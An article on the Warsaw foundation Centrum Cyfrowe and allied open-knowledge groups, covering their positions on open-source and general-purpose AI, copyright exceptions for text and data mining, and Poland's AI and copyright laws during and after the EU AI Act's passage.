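# Centrum Cyfrowe on open source and general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

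## Centrum Cyfrowe, its allies and the making of the AI Act

Centrum Cyfrowe (Polish for "Digital Centre") is a Warsaw foundation that works on copyright, open education and digital cultural heritage. It belongs to a small network of groups that campaign for open access to knowledge. Members of this network tried to influence the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act between 2021 and 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. These rules matter most to the open-knowledge groups because many such models are released under open-source licences and most large ones are trained on copyrighted material.

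### The foundation and its allies

Igor Ostrowski and Alek Tarkowski founded the centre in 2010 as an autonomous unit of another foundation, Projekt: Polska, according to OER World Map's *Who are we?*. It became an independent foundation in October 2015. Centrum Cyfrowe's *What we do* lists four strategic goals, two of which are close to AI policy: advocacy for laws that support users' rights and the open circulation of content online, and a civic voice in public debate about technology.

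Tarkowski, a sociologist who had advised Poland's prime minister on digital policy, led the centre for ten years. At the start of 2021 he handed it over to two co-directors, Magdalena Biernat and Aleksandra Janus. Maria Drabczyk, also a sociologist, arrived that September to lead the advocacy team and soon joined the board. She now chairs the board and is a member of the AI working group at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

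Centrum Cyfrowe is a small organisation, with eight employees and an income of about 2.4 million złoty (roughly half a million euros) in 2023. Its *Sprawozdanie z działalności fundacji* (2025), the activity report for 2023 required by Polish law, divides the year's work into open culture, open education, open science and advocacy. The advocacy items are cooperation with international partners, interviews with researchers about copyright and a partnership with a Polish economics conference. The AI Act is not among them, though such a brief form could easily leave out a statement or a signature.

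When Tarkowski stepped down he moved to Open Future, a think tank that he and Paul Keller had founded in 2020. It launched publicly in March 2021 with a four-year grant of €1 million from the charitable fund Arcadia, to strengthen European advocacy by organisations for open knowledge (Open Future, 2021). Tarkowski also kept a role at Centrum Cyfrowe. Its *Changes in the leadership of our organisation* named him head of the new oversight board, and at the end of 2022 its *2023 will bring some changes* still listed him as chair of the board, by then called the Foundation Council. In *About me*, Tarkowski mentions the council seat and one on the board of Creative Commons, which he held from 2021 to 2024. His roles at Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe therefore overlapped for at least the first half of the AI Act's passage, and probably longer.

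Both organisations are also members of COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association of activists, researchers and civil-society groups that campaigns for the public domain. Tarkowski was one of its founders, Keller is its president, and COMMUNIA's *Maria Drabczyk* lists her as vice-president. Centrum Cyfrowe is also the Polish national coordinator of Knowledge Rights 21, a programme that seeks changes in European law and practice so that people can use knowledge more freely, particularly through libraries and archives. It also considers itself part of Creative Commons, the movement behind the best-known open licences.

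The organisations in the network share many people but should not be treated as a single voice. Open Future is a separate Dutch foundation with its own boards and funders, which are listed on its *Transparency* page. COMMUNIA warns on its *Members* page against treating an individual member's employer as an affiliate of the association. Organisational membership is a stronger link, since a member may help to shape a common position, but it does not show that the member agreed to any particular text. Centrum Cyfrowe has at times openly adopted its allies' positions. In *Our response to European Commission's review of the CDSM Directive*, a 2026 statement on copyright, it aligned itself with the submission by COMMUNIA and Knowledge Rights 21. Its endorsement should not be assumed where it gave none, as with the best-known joint paper on open source in the AI Act, which Open Future and five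 other organisations signed in July 2023 and Centrum Cyfrowe did not.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, so the same technique could face no duties in a video game but heavy ones in a hospital. A model with no fixed purpose fits badly into such a scheme. The draft did not cover general-purpose AI, and it contained nothing on open-source development.

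The 2021 proposal for the Act also had no rules on training with copyrighted works. Widła (2025), in *Między prawem publicznym a prawem prywatnym*, a Polish law article on the Act and copyright, points out that generative AI was already known in 2021. Lawyers were then arguing mainly about whether anyone could own its output. Attention turned to the training material only after generative tools reached the general public and authors and publishers began to protest.

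Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were the first to bring general-purpose AI into the text. In May 2022 they discussed a French draft whose definition expressly included systems released as open-source software, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. According to the cover note to that text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), some of the requirements for high-risk systems would extend to general-purpose AI, but only after an implementing act had specified how, based on a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The governments excluded AI used solely for research and development but wrote no provision for open source.

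The draft Act still did not address copyright. A week after the Council's decision, Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) argued that copyright should not restrict AI training and noted with relief that the Act did not interfere. Copyright stayed out of the draft for about another five months.

While two European Parliament committees worked on the AI Act, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google released a new generation of chatbots and models. The committees adopted a report with 771 amendments on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

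Parliament's version differed from the earlier texts in three relevant ways. It defined "foundation models", roughly models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and added Article 28b, which gave their providers specific duties regardless of how the models were eventually used. It exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, but not foundation models. It also required providers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

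Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met in the trilogue, the closed talks that settle an EU law's final wording, and reached a deal in December 2023. They replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". They set basic duties for all providers of such models, added further ones for providers of models with "systemic risk", and exempted open-source providers from some of them. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

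### Open source and the duties of model providers

For ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The author publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. An AI model has more parts, and a developer can publish some and withhold others.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further for a new purpose. The code consists of the programs that build, train and run the model. The data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. Documentation describes for outsiders how the developer trained and tested the model, what it is for and where it tends to fail. Short standard forms of documentation are called "model cards" and "data sheets".

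Many models advertised as open are released with only their weights. Users can run and adapt such a model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Whether these models should count as open is disputed, and the answer determines who benefits from any legal exemption. The final Act's definition, which Widła quotes, requires published weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not training data.

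Supporters of an exemption for open-source developers argue that people who share their work for others to inspect provide a check on large companies that sell closed systems, and that volunteers and small firms cannot afford a compliance department. But an open licence does not make a model harmless, and a company could publish a risky product under one simply to escape the law.

Parliament tried to satisfy both sides by granting the exemption but limiting it. A component lost its protection once a provider put it on the market as part of a high-risk system, a system for a prohibited practice, or one with special transparency duties, such as a system that talks directly to people. The exemption never covered foundation models. In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), published on the day of the committee vote, Keller doubted that much of the exemption remained.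 By his reading, it might cover only components that do nothing useful by themselves.

Keller also found that Article 28b contradicted one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The article applied to foundation models even when their providers released them under open licences, but under the recital, posting open-source components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market. A developer who uploaded a foundation model for anyone to download could not tell whether the article's duties applied. Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them, so a cautious developer would have had to assume that the duties did apply.

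Keller also objected to the duties that Article 28b placed on providers of foundation models. The article required them to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, test the model throughout its development, draw up technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. Keller thought this both too broad and too vague (he counted the word "appropriate" six times in the article) and feared that only the largest companies could comply, which would shield them from competition. He proposed baseline duties for every foundation model, open or closed, and additional duties for those deployed at scale or offered commercially.

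Business groups went further. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, had complained in December 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach, and that nobody knew how it would affect open source. By contrast, more than fifty AI experts called for meaningful scrutiny of these models in a paper from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and warned that narrow evaluations could become a box-ticking exercise.

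The underlying practical question in the quarrel is who can prevent harm. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model knows how employers will use the tool, but it cannot see how the model became biased. The model's maker knows a lot about how it was trained but very little about the thousands of products that may be built on it. If the firm had all the duties, it would have to vouch for things it cannot examine, while giving them all to the maker could make someone who gives a model away answer for uses they never heard of.

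### Training data and the copyright exceptions

The remaining dispute is over what providers must disclose about training data. Parliament's summary covered only copyrighted material and applied only to generative models. Keller thought this made sense for copyright but was a poor rule for safety, since biased or unlawfully collected data can do damage whoever owns it. He wanted disclosure for all types of AI system and all types of data, and compared it to the list of ingredients on food. He expected objections based on privacy and trade secrets. He accepted that publishing details of a dataset could expose personal information, and thought lawmakers would have to deal with that, but he thought they should reject the trade secrets objection.

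Copyright nonetheless became the main ground for disclosure because of an older law, the Copyright Directive of 2019. To train a model, a developer first copies large numbers of works, which normally requires the owners' permission unless an exception applies. The directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of texts and data to find patterns or other information.

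Article 3 applies to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums. They may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot forbid it.

Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose. It too requires lawful access. Article 4(3) adds a condition that has become central to the debate on AI. Rightsholders may opt out by reserving their works, and for material online they must do so by machine-readable means. Suppose a company wants to train a commercial model on a newspaper archive that anyone can read online. If the publisher has made no reservation, the company may copy the articles for mining without asking or paying. If the publisher has made a valid one, the company needs a licence. A university mining the same archive for scientific research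 can ignore the reservation.

Disclosure and copyright became linked because an opt-out is of little use to a publisher who cannot find out whether developers respect it. Developers also face a difficulty, because no single way of opting out is generally accepted. The most common is robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Widła observes that it was not designed to carry legal declarations. He reads the few early court rulings, from Hamburg in 2024 and Copenhagen in 2025, as leaning towards accepting even an opt-out written in ordinary prose. That favours authors but makes compliance harder for small open-source projects that run a crawler and have no lawyers.

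Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 4 covers generative AI. The directive dates from 2019, before the generative AI boom, and does not mention training such models. The prevailing view among lawyers is that training counts as text and data mining, and the AI Act strengthened this view by referring providers to the opt-out in Article 4(3). A minority of scholars reply that training goes beyond mining, or that it harms the market for the original works more than any copyright exception is allowed to. Even on the prevailing view, the exception permits only copying works, not distributing them again through a model's output. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its model had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them for users. The judgment is still open to appeal.

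## What Centrum Cyfrowe itself wrote and signed

Centrum Cyfrowe's first known statement on general-purpose models in the AI Act dates from October 2023, when the trilogue was already in its fifth round. The foundation's earlier consultation responses were on copyright, such as its July 2022 comments on Poland's plans for implementing the Copyright Directive. Of the English-language copyright news items it published between April 2022 and October 2023, only the last is about AI. The others deal with upload filters, library e-books and exceptions for researchers.

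In November 2021, 114 civil-society organisations set out their demands for the Act in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. Access Now's *civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* followed in the summer of 2023, as the trilogue began. Both texts focused on surveillance, discrimination, and access to asylum and welfare, so signing either would be weak evidence of a view on open-source models.

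### The October 2023 statement

Centrum Cyfrowe signed Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) with Creative Commons, its Italian chapter and COMMUNIA. The four signatories addressed the trilogue negotiators, who were due to meet on 24 October. Centrum Cyfrowe put the statement on its own website that day and explained in its *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) that it supported the approach as a member of both Creative Commons and COMMUNIA.

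The signatories wanted lighter transparency duties, though not an exemption, for small companies, non-commercial developers and models built with free and open-source software. They expected heavy duties to leave AI development to a few rich firms. They also wanted developers to be open about all their training data, copyrighted or not, without having to list every item. They argued that such a list was impractical and unnecessary for checking whether developers respect opt-outs. The second point is debatable, because a publisher that has opted out needs to know whether a developer copied its site, and a general description may not reveal this.

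The signatories asked lawmakers to leave the two copyright exceptions for text and data mining as they were, because these "offer legal certainty and strike the right balance". The foundation's later work makes the claim about legal certainty hard to defend.

The December deal required a training-data summary and a copyright policy. Both ideas were already being negotiated when the four organisations wrote their statement, so it cannot be the origin of either.

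### The dispute over Poland's copyright law

Four months later, Poland's culture ministry proposed limiting the two exceptions. EU directives take effect through national laws, and Poland had missed the June 2021 deadline for this one. The ministry's new draft, sent out for consultation on 15 February 2024, contained both TDM exceptions but barred anyone from using them to create generative AI models. The ministry argued that AI's abilities had been much less apparent in 2019, and that AI could now produce "works" comparable to human ones in artistic and commercial value. It therefore thought it fair to assume that lawmakers had not meant the exceptions for AI.

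The ban also applied to universities, so a linguistics department could have mined a newspaper archive to study Polish word endings, but not to train a Polish chatbot.

Centrum Cyfrowe (2024) replied on 28 February with a long opinion addressed to Andrzej Wyrobiec, an undersecretary of state at the ministry. Much of it concerned other matters, such as letting users sue rightsholders who obstruct lawful uses of a work. On generative AI, the foundation called the exclusion wholly unjustified and contrary to EU law, and argued on four grounds that the ministry had misread the directive.

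It began with explanatory texts from 2019, in which the European Parliament and the Commission described the general exception, now Article 4, as a contribution to the development of "data analytics and artificial intelligence". This shows that lawmakers had AI in mind, but not necessarily generative AI, since in 2019 most people would have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean systems that sort, recognise or predict things.

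The foundation's second, more recent piece of evidence was the Commission's answer to a parliamentary question it had received in February 2023 about AI-generated art and artists' rights. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, replied in March that the TDM exceptions were relevant to AI and that they balanced the protection of rightsholders, including artists, against the interest in mining, "including by AI developers". ChatGPT had been public for four months by then, so Breton must have known what kind of AI the question was about, though a commissioner's answer does not bind the courts.

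The foundation then turned to the AI Act, whose agreed text was awaiting Parliament's final vote. The Act obliged providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training. This was probably the best of the four arguments, because it rested on a law rather than a commentary. Its weakness was that the clause did not mention Article 3, the exception for the researchers the foundation was most worried about. Finally, the foundation noted that legal scholars commonly read the exceptions the same way, citing Martin Senftleben, Thomas Margoni and Martin Kretschmer among others.

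It also argued that Poland had no authority to make this decision. The directive defines text and data mining, and a term defined in EU law must mean the same in every member state, so a national parliament may not narrow it. According to the foundation, no other EU country had tried. It added that EU law did not define "generative models of artificial intelligence", the phrase on which the Polish exclusion depended. The argument is strong, but it depends on the other four, because the Polish clause narrowed nothing if training a generative model was never text and data mining.

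The foundation feared that the exclusion could completely stop research on AI models in Poland and make it harder for Polish scientists to join international consortia. It gave the example of PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model), an open model that a group of public research institutions had started to build in November 2023. The foundation argued that developers could not realistically ask every author for permission, and that the EU had chosen exceptions for this reason.

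Centrum Cyfrowe also wanted the research exception to let scientists share the works on which they trained a model, so that others could check and repeat the research. Under existing Polish law, it was unclear whether two institutions in the same consortium could build a common collection of texts. The foundation objected to a proposal to limit researchers to 20 per cent of a work under a separate exception, and asked whether literary scholars were supposed to stop reading in the middle of a chapter. Its own draft clause would have allowed the use of whole works for research, including text and data mining, as far as a non-commercial purpose justified it. The non-commercial condition would have been awkward for open-source AI, because an open licence normally lets companies use the model commercially.

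Open Future (2024) sent the same official a shorter letter on the same day, dealing only with TDM. Its legal case was nearly identical, including the 2019 documents, Breton's reply and the ban on narrowing an EU concept. Open Future also filled the gap in the argument based on the AI Act by citing a recital that it read as placing generative training within both exceptions. It was blunter than the foundation about PLLuM, writing that further work would "become impossible".

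Open Future also proposed more for creators. It asked the EU and its member states to create a standard way of opting out and to support collective licensing, in which an organisation opts out on behalf of its members and then sells licences to AI companies. It noted that Pictoright in the Netherlands and SACEM in France had already opted out for their members. Its most ambitious proposal was a charge on the revenues of companies whose generative models are trained on publicly available data. The money would go into a public fund for culture and shared knowledge, which could support artists, digital libraries or projects like Wikipedia. Open Future compared the fund to the Polish Film Institute, which film companies help to finance. It stressed that the fund would not pay individual authors for the use of their works, because they were meant to be paid through opt-outs and licensing. The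 priorities in Centrum Cyfrowe's opinion include no similar charge.

Creators had reason to want the exclusion, because the exceptions can let a developer use their work without permission or payment to build a system that competes with them. Centrum Cyfrowe's *AI mówi po polsku* (2024) recounts a similar complaint by Polish press publishers about PLLuM. When the consortium asked them for articles in March 2024, their trade body replied that the offer mentioned neither a licence nor payment and that publishers risked losing control of their material. It disputed that copyright exceptions applied to generative AI at all and called for paid licences.

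The ministry dropped the exclusion before the law came into force on 20 September 2024. Centrum Cyfrowe had asked for this, but Open Future and perhaps others had objected to the exclusion too, so it is impossible to tell whose letter, if any, changed the ministry's mind. The AI Act had also become law in the meantime, which may have mattered more than any of the letters.

### Poland's AI law

The foundation's next submission was about enforcing the AI Act. Each member state must appoint authorities to do this, and the Polish government planned to create a new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. On 12 November 2024 the foundation and Instrat, a Polish think tank, sent a joint position on the government's draft to Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs (Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe, 2024).

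They welcomed the regulator but doubted that its members would understand the technology. The draft allowed the chair to be an expert in AI "or law". They wanted "or law" deleted, so that a lawyer could be chair only if they also knew about AI. They also wanted at least three members with experience of designing and deploying AI systems, instead of the one in the draft. Two of them could be recruited in an open competition and serve as deputy chairs with a vote. If the government did not agree, it could appoint two people from public research bodies such as NASK, a member of the PLLuM consortium, or at least let them attend meetings as advisers.

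The draft also created a Social Council to advise the regulator. Foundations and associations could nominate candidates to it only if their statutes named the development of AI as a goal. Neither Instrat nor Centrum Cyfrowe met that condition, nor did Panoptykon, a well-known Polish digital-rights group. Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe asked the government to admit organisations that work on the social, economic, legal or ethical side of digital technology in general. They clearly stood to benefit from the change, though it is hard to see why a council meant to represent society should exclude such groups. They also wanted ethics added to the list of relevant expertise, and they wanted the council to have a say in choosing the regulator's deputy chairs, a decision the draft left to the prime minister and the chair.

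The AI Act requires some public bodies and other users of high-risk AI to assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights. The two foundations' third main request was for the regulator to issue guidance on these assessments and answer questions, so that a town hall buying a system for welfare claims, for example, would not have to work out the method by itself.

The letter does not mention open source or general-purpose models. This may be partly because, under the Act, the European Commission and its AI Office supervise general-purpose models, which leaves national regulators little to do there.

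Poland's AI law took effect in August 2026, 21 months after the letter. Given that gap, a match between one of the requests and the final text would be weak evidence that the two foundations had caused it.

### "AI speaks Polish"

In the same month the foundation published its first detailed work on open-source AI, *AI speaks Polish*, which describes how two groups set out to build open language models for Polish. Tarkowski wrote it for Open Future and Kuba Piwowar for Centrum Cyfrowe, with Michał Owczarek, a doctoral student at SWPS University in Warsaw.

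They argue that a country does not have to leave language models to a few global companies. The largest models cost more than any Polish institution can afford, but a small one can be useful if its builders choose the data carefully and start from openly released components. Local models can also handle Polish idiom and culture better, and an organisation can run them on its own machines without sending its data abroad.

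One of the two groups, SpeakLeash, began in 2022, after the open model BLOOM came out covering 46 languages but not Polish. Its online community has more than a thousand members, about a tenth of whom work on the model directly. Members gathered Polish texts from the web and elsewhere, and a small team used them to train a model called Bielik, released in April 2024. The computing power came from Cyfronet, a public supercomputing centre in Kraków that was testing 256 new processors at the time. The other group, PLLuM, is a more conventional project of six research institutions with a ministry grant of 14.5 million złoty (over €3 million).

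The report also gives some support to the fear the foundation expressed in February. PLLuM's developers collected all the openly licensed Polish text they could find, about 8 billion words, and found in trials that it was not enough to train a model. They then signed dozens of agreements with publishers and public institutions, including one with the media group Agora, which gave its material for free. Even this was not enough, so they also used text gathered from the web. Without a TDM exception, they would have lost data they could not replace. SpeakLeash also used web text but removed pages whose owners had objected in robots.txt or in some other way, so even volunteers can respect opt-outs, though it may take them time.

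The authors based the report on interviews with people who build Polish models, and thank seven of them by name. They analysed the interviews themselves, then used Gemini, ChatGPT and NotebookLM to check for anything they had missed. The interviews are a reasonable way to learn how developers work and what gets in their way, but a poor way to judge the copyright dispute, because they left out the people whose texts the developers wanted. PLLuM had not yet released a model, so the report could describe its plans but not its results.

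The developers feared that regulation would favour large technology companies, which can pay for lawyers. The main example was data protection law in medicine, not the AI Act's duties for model providers. The authors concluded that regulation should be more flexible and that smaller developers needed support, but they proposed no change to the AI Act. They saw a possible advantage in the Act, because collections made for open models might meet its transparency requirements more easily.

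### The position in 2026

By 2026 the foundation was asking for much more. *European digital sovereignty requires a wide adoption of open source principles*, a February paper on the EU's planned open-source strategy, urged the European Commission to make open source the default in public tenders and research funding. Jarosław Kopeć wrote it for Instrat with Drabczyk, who wrote for Centrum Cyfrowe. They wanted any AI system used by a public administration to have open weights and source code, so that outsiders could audit it and the administration could change supplier, but they did not ask for open training data. They also called for European collections of training text, money for small language models, and confirmation that Article 3 covers publicly funded AI training.

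*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026), published in June, helps explain that last request. It reports on eight interviews with people from seven European projects and was commissioned by COMMUNIA for the Commission's review of the Copyright Directive. Every partner in PLLuM is a research institution, so the consortium could have relied on Article 3 and ignored opt-outs, but it chose Article 4 so that companies could use the finished model. SOOFI, a German project, started under Article 3 and switched for the same reason. Public funders often require an open model that businesses can use, and developers worry that this condition disqualifies them from the research exception.

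Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects that rely on the exceptions chose Article 4, but their own descriptions of the projects are less clear-cut. The Slovenian project GAMS relies on Article 3. The OpenEuroLLM consortium assumes that Article 3 covers its training and that it could therefore lawfully use opted-out material, but it avoids that material anyway. A repository of climate publications also avoids opted-out material that it believes it could lawfully use, to protect its reputation.

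Caution about copyright is expensive for developers. One interviewee said that filtering out works with opt-outs written in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the project's total computing budget. Another project, HPLT, spent €6 million on cleaning web data in 200 languages, but its developers do not know whether they may share the result, so other teams may have to repeat the work. The Dutch project GPT-NL avoided almost all web data, including Wikipedia, because it could not tell whether Wikipedia's licence would oblige it to release its model on the same terms.

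Centrum Cyfrowe's *New study* makes four demands based on these findings. EU law should state that AI training counts as text and data mining under both articles, and that releasing a model as open source is already compatible with Article 3. Research institutions should have a right to share training data for validation and peer review. Researchers who follow proper procedures in good faith should be safe from copyright claims, a protection the foundation sought for museums and libraries in 2024. Europe should build a public collection of training texts.

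Rightsholders have an obvious objection to the first demand, because they cannot opt out of Article 3. If a university may train on a newspaper's articles against the publisher's wishes and then release a model that any company can use, the publisher's opt-out loses much of its value. The study doesn't include publishers' responses, because the researchers interviewed only developers and one organisation that collects data. The foundation could reply that open models benefit everyone, including the newspaper, but this is unlikely to persuade a publisher that hoped to sell licences.

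In October 2023 Centrum Cyfrowe signed a statement that the exceptions "offer legal certainty". In its 2026 response to the Commission's review, it called the directive "insufficient for the digital realities of 2026" and asked for a comprehensive regulation to harmonise users' rights across the EU. Unlike a directive, an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a national government would have far less room to add an exclusion like the one Poland drafted in 2024.

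## What its allies asked for in joint statements

Centrum Cyfrowe's allies addressed open-source models earlier and in much more detail than the foundation did. In April 2023, several of them asked Parliament to exempt open general-purpose models from most of the Act. By December, one of them, Open Future, was complaining that negotiators had exempted such models from too much of it.

### First requests

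Open Future was wary of a broad exemption at first. Its *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, written a month after the Council settled its position in December 2022, warned of loopholes that malicious actors could use. It favoured an idea from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Developers who gave away an open model would be exempt from the duties for general-purpose AI, provided they published the information other firms needed to comply when they built on it.

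On 14 April 2023 Open Future and seven other organisations sent a letter, *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), to four members of the European Parliament working on the Act. The draft then exempted open-source components but not general-purpose models. The organisations asked for the clause excluding models to be deleted, but Parliament kept it. Without that clause, an open model would have come under the Act only if someone deployed it commercially or for a use that was high-risk, banned or subject to special transparency duties.

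### The July 2023 paper

Six of the eight organisations made a more modest request on 26 July, before the main trilogue talks. Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which Centrum Cyfrowe and COMMUNIA did not sign. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that builds open language models, and LAION, from Hamburg, releases large public datasets of captioned images. GitHub and Hugging Face are companies that run platforms for sharing code and models.

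The six made five recommendations:

1. The Act should define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining it.
2. Developers should not acquire duties by working together on open-source components or posting them in public repositories.
3. The planned AI Office should coordinate national regulators and involve open-source developers in its work.
4. Researchers should be free to do limited testing in real-world conditions, for example through public demos, which Parliament's research exemption seemed to rule out.
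5. The duties for foundation models should vary with how a model is used and developed.

The six divided the foundation model duties in Parliament's Article 28b into two layers. Baseline duties would apply to every provider that put a foundation model into service or made it available on the market, whether the model was open or closed. Additional duties would apply to providers that made a model available on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. They would also apply to a provider that put a model into service without selling it, such as a university running a free chatbot, if the model exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office.

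The paper identifies the baseline duties by paragraph number, so readers can match the two layers to the wording of Article 28b on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Paragraph of Article 28b | Duty | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | Baseline |
| 2(b) | Examine data sources for suitability and bias | Baseline |
| 2(e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for firms that build on the model | Baseline |
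| 4 | For generative AI: tell people they are dealing with AI, guard against illegal output, summarise copyrighted training data | Baseline |
| 2(c) | Reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity, with extensive testing | Additional |
| 2(d) | Limit and measure energy use | Additional |
| 2(f) | Run a quality management system | Additional |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database | Additional |
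| 3 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Additional |

In an announcement with the same title as the paper, Open Future stressed that it "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models. The announcement tied the additional duties to commercial use alone and left out the threshold, which made the scheme sound more lenient than it was.

But the paper's second recommendation opened a large gap in the baseline. If posting a model in a public repository counted as neither putting it into service nor making it available on the market, a group that only uploaded its model might have had no duties. Keller had pointed out in May that Parliament's text was contradictory on this question. The six wanted to settle it in the developers' favour, which for some developers would have come close to the exemption the six said they were not seeking.

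### Why lighter duties might be fair

The signatories' main argument was that Parliament had written Article 28b with large commercial developers in mind. A quality management system normally requires a finished product to set standards for and staff who know both the law and the technology, and volunteers have neither. EleutherAI worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and it is unclear who in such a group would have had to keep documents for ten years. Open projects also tend to train models on computers they don't own. EleutherAI could not report all the energy data that Parliament wanted because its cloud providers treated some of it as proprietary.

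EleutherAI's example was Pythia, a set of 16 language models that it released with 154 snapshots of each, so that researchers could study how a model changes during training. It feared having to document, test and report on every snapshot as if each were a separate commercial product. It put the number of snapshots at over 5,000, although the figures in the April letter come to just under 2,500. A sensible regulator would probably have accepted one set of documents for all of them, but Article 28b did not guarantee this.

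There is some independent evidence that open developers find transparency easier. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten providers on 12 of the 22 requirements they found in Parliament's text. EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20 for disclosing its data and computing resources. BigScience, an open project supported by Hugging Face, was the only provider to reach 75 per cent overall, while Anthropic and two others scored below 25 per cent. Closed models did better on deployment requirements, where Google's PaLM 2 got 11 points out of 12.

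These results do not quite support the July paper. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that providers could meet all 12 requirements, which suggests that much of Parliament's text was workable. However, they scored only what outsiders could check from public information, so their study does not show whether a volunteer group could have run a quality management system.

The six also pointed to draft EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability, which exempted open-source software supplied outside commerce and put the duties on the manufacturer who builds it into a product. The comparison with ordinary software is useful but imperfect because, as the signatories noted, source code is usually enough to explain how a conventional program behaves, whereas understanding a model requires knowing how its developers trained it. A manufacturer can therefore meet these duties for an open model only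 if the developers have documented it well.

### Objections to the scheme

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model it hosts can correct the model or switch it off, but the developer of an open model can't do either to copies that other people have downloaded. In its announcement of the paper, Creative Commons conceded that open-source AI can make harmful uses "more accessible to more people". Testing before release is therefore especially important for open models, yet the scheme moved the most extensive testing duty, in paragraph 2(c), into the additional layer. The paper describes practical difficulties with quality management, outside experts, energy reporting and long-term record keeping, but none specific to that paragraph. The baseline would still have required some testing for foreseeable risks.

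The signatories could reply that openness lets outsiders find faults that a company might miss or hide. Their best example was Lensa, an app that made glamorous portraits from personal photos and produced sexualised images of women. It used Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on a LAION dataset. Because the dataset was public, a journalist could search it and find images that made such results more likely. Outsiders could not have done this with a closed model. But the journalist found the cause only after the app had reached the public, and copies of the model already in use were not withdrawn as a result.

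Some of the signatories also had a financial interest. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face both depend on developers uploading their work, so a rule that uploading creates no duties would protect their businesses as well as volunteers. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company had been involved in the EU's deliberations since 2021, and its chief executive had told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt developers. Microsoft's ownership of GitHub is also in tension with the claim that lighter duties would reduce the power of large technology companies. The paper disclosed that its signatories included commercial organisations, and the other four were non-profits. The companies' interests are a reason to check the practical claims closely, but don't make them wrong.

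The commercial-use test is also open to abuse. A company could give a model away and make its money from hosting or support. The draft attached to the April letter had already addressed this by treating a component as potentially commercial if the provider charged for technical support, used a platform to earn money from other services, or used personal data for most purposes other than improving security and compatibility. A company that released a powerful model for free simply to weaken a competitor would be harder to catch. The AI Office's threshold might have covered such a company, but only if it had also put the model into service, and the six did not suggest where the threshold should lie.

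### Open Future's complaint about the December deal

The trilogue deal of December 2023 also had two tiers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (14 December 2023), Keller called this structure "very similar" to the July proposal, but he objected to the exemption negotiators had added for open-source models without systemic risk. Developers of these models would not have to meet the basic transparency and documentation duties, though they would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

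Keller thought the result perverse, because an open model could now be less transparent than a closed one. Any well-run open-source project would meet the waived duties anyway, so the exemption did less for honest developers than for companies that wanted to avoid documentation and could do so by choosing an open licence. Keller asked the negotiators to keep the exemption for finished AI systems but drop it for models. Tarkowski added on Mastodon that the lack of an agreed standard for open-source AI made it easier to advertise a model as open while withholding important parts.

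Open Future had asked for almost the opposite in April, when it wanted the open-source exemption to include general-purpose models. At that time, an exemption would have spared volunteers the heavy requirements of Article 28b. By December the duties had changed, and it spared them only paperwork that Keller considered easy.

The exemption partly addresses his criticism, because developers must publish some information about a model to qualify. Keller acknowledged that this goes well beyond what an open-source licence normally requires. Users would therefore get part of the documentation, though they might learn little about how the developer had tested the model. Other July signatories were less worried. Three days earlier, Creative Commons had responded to the deal with a post titled *EU AI Act final version appears to include promising changes* (2023).

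### The October 2023 statement on training data

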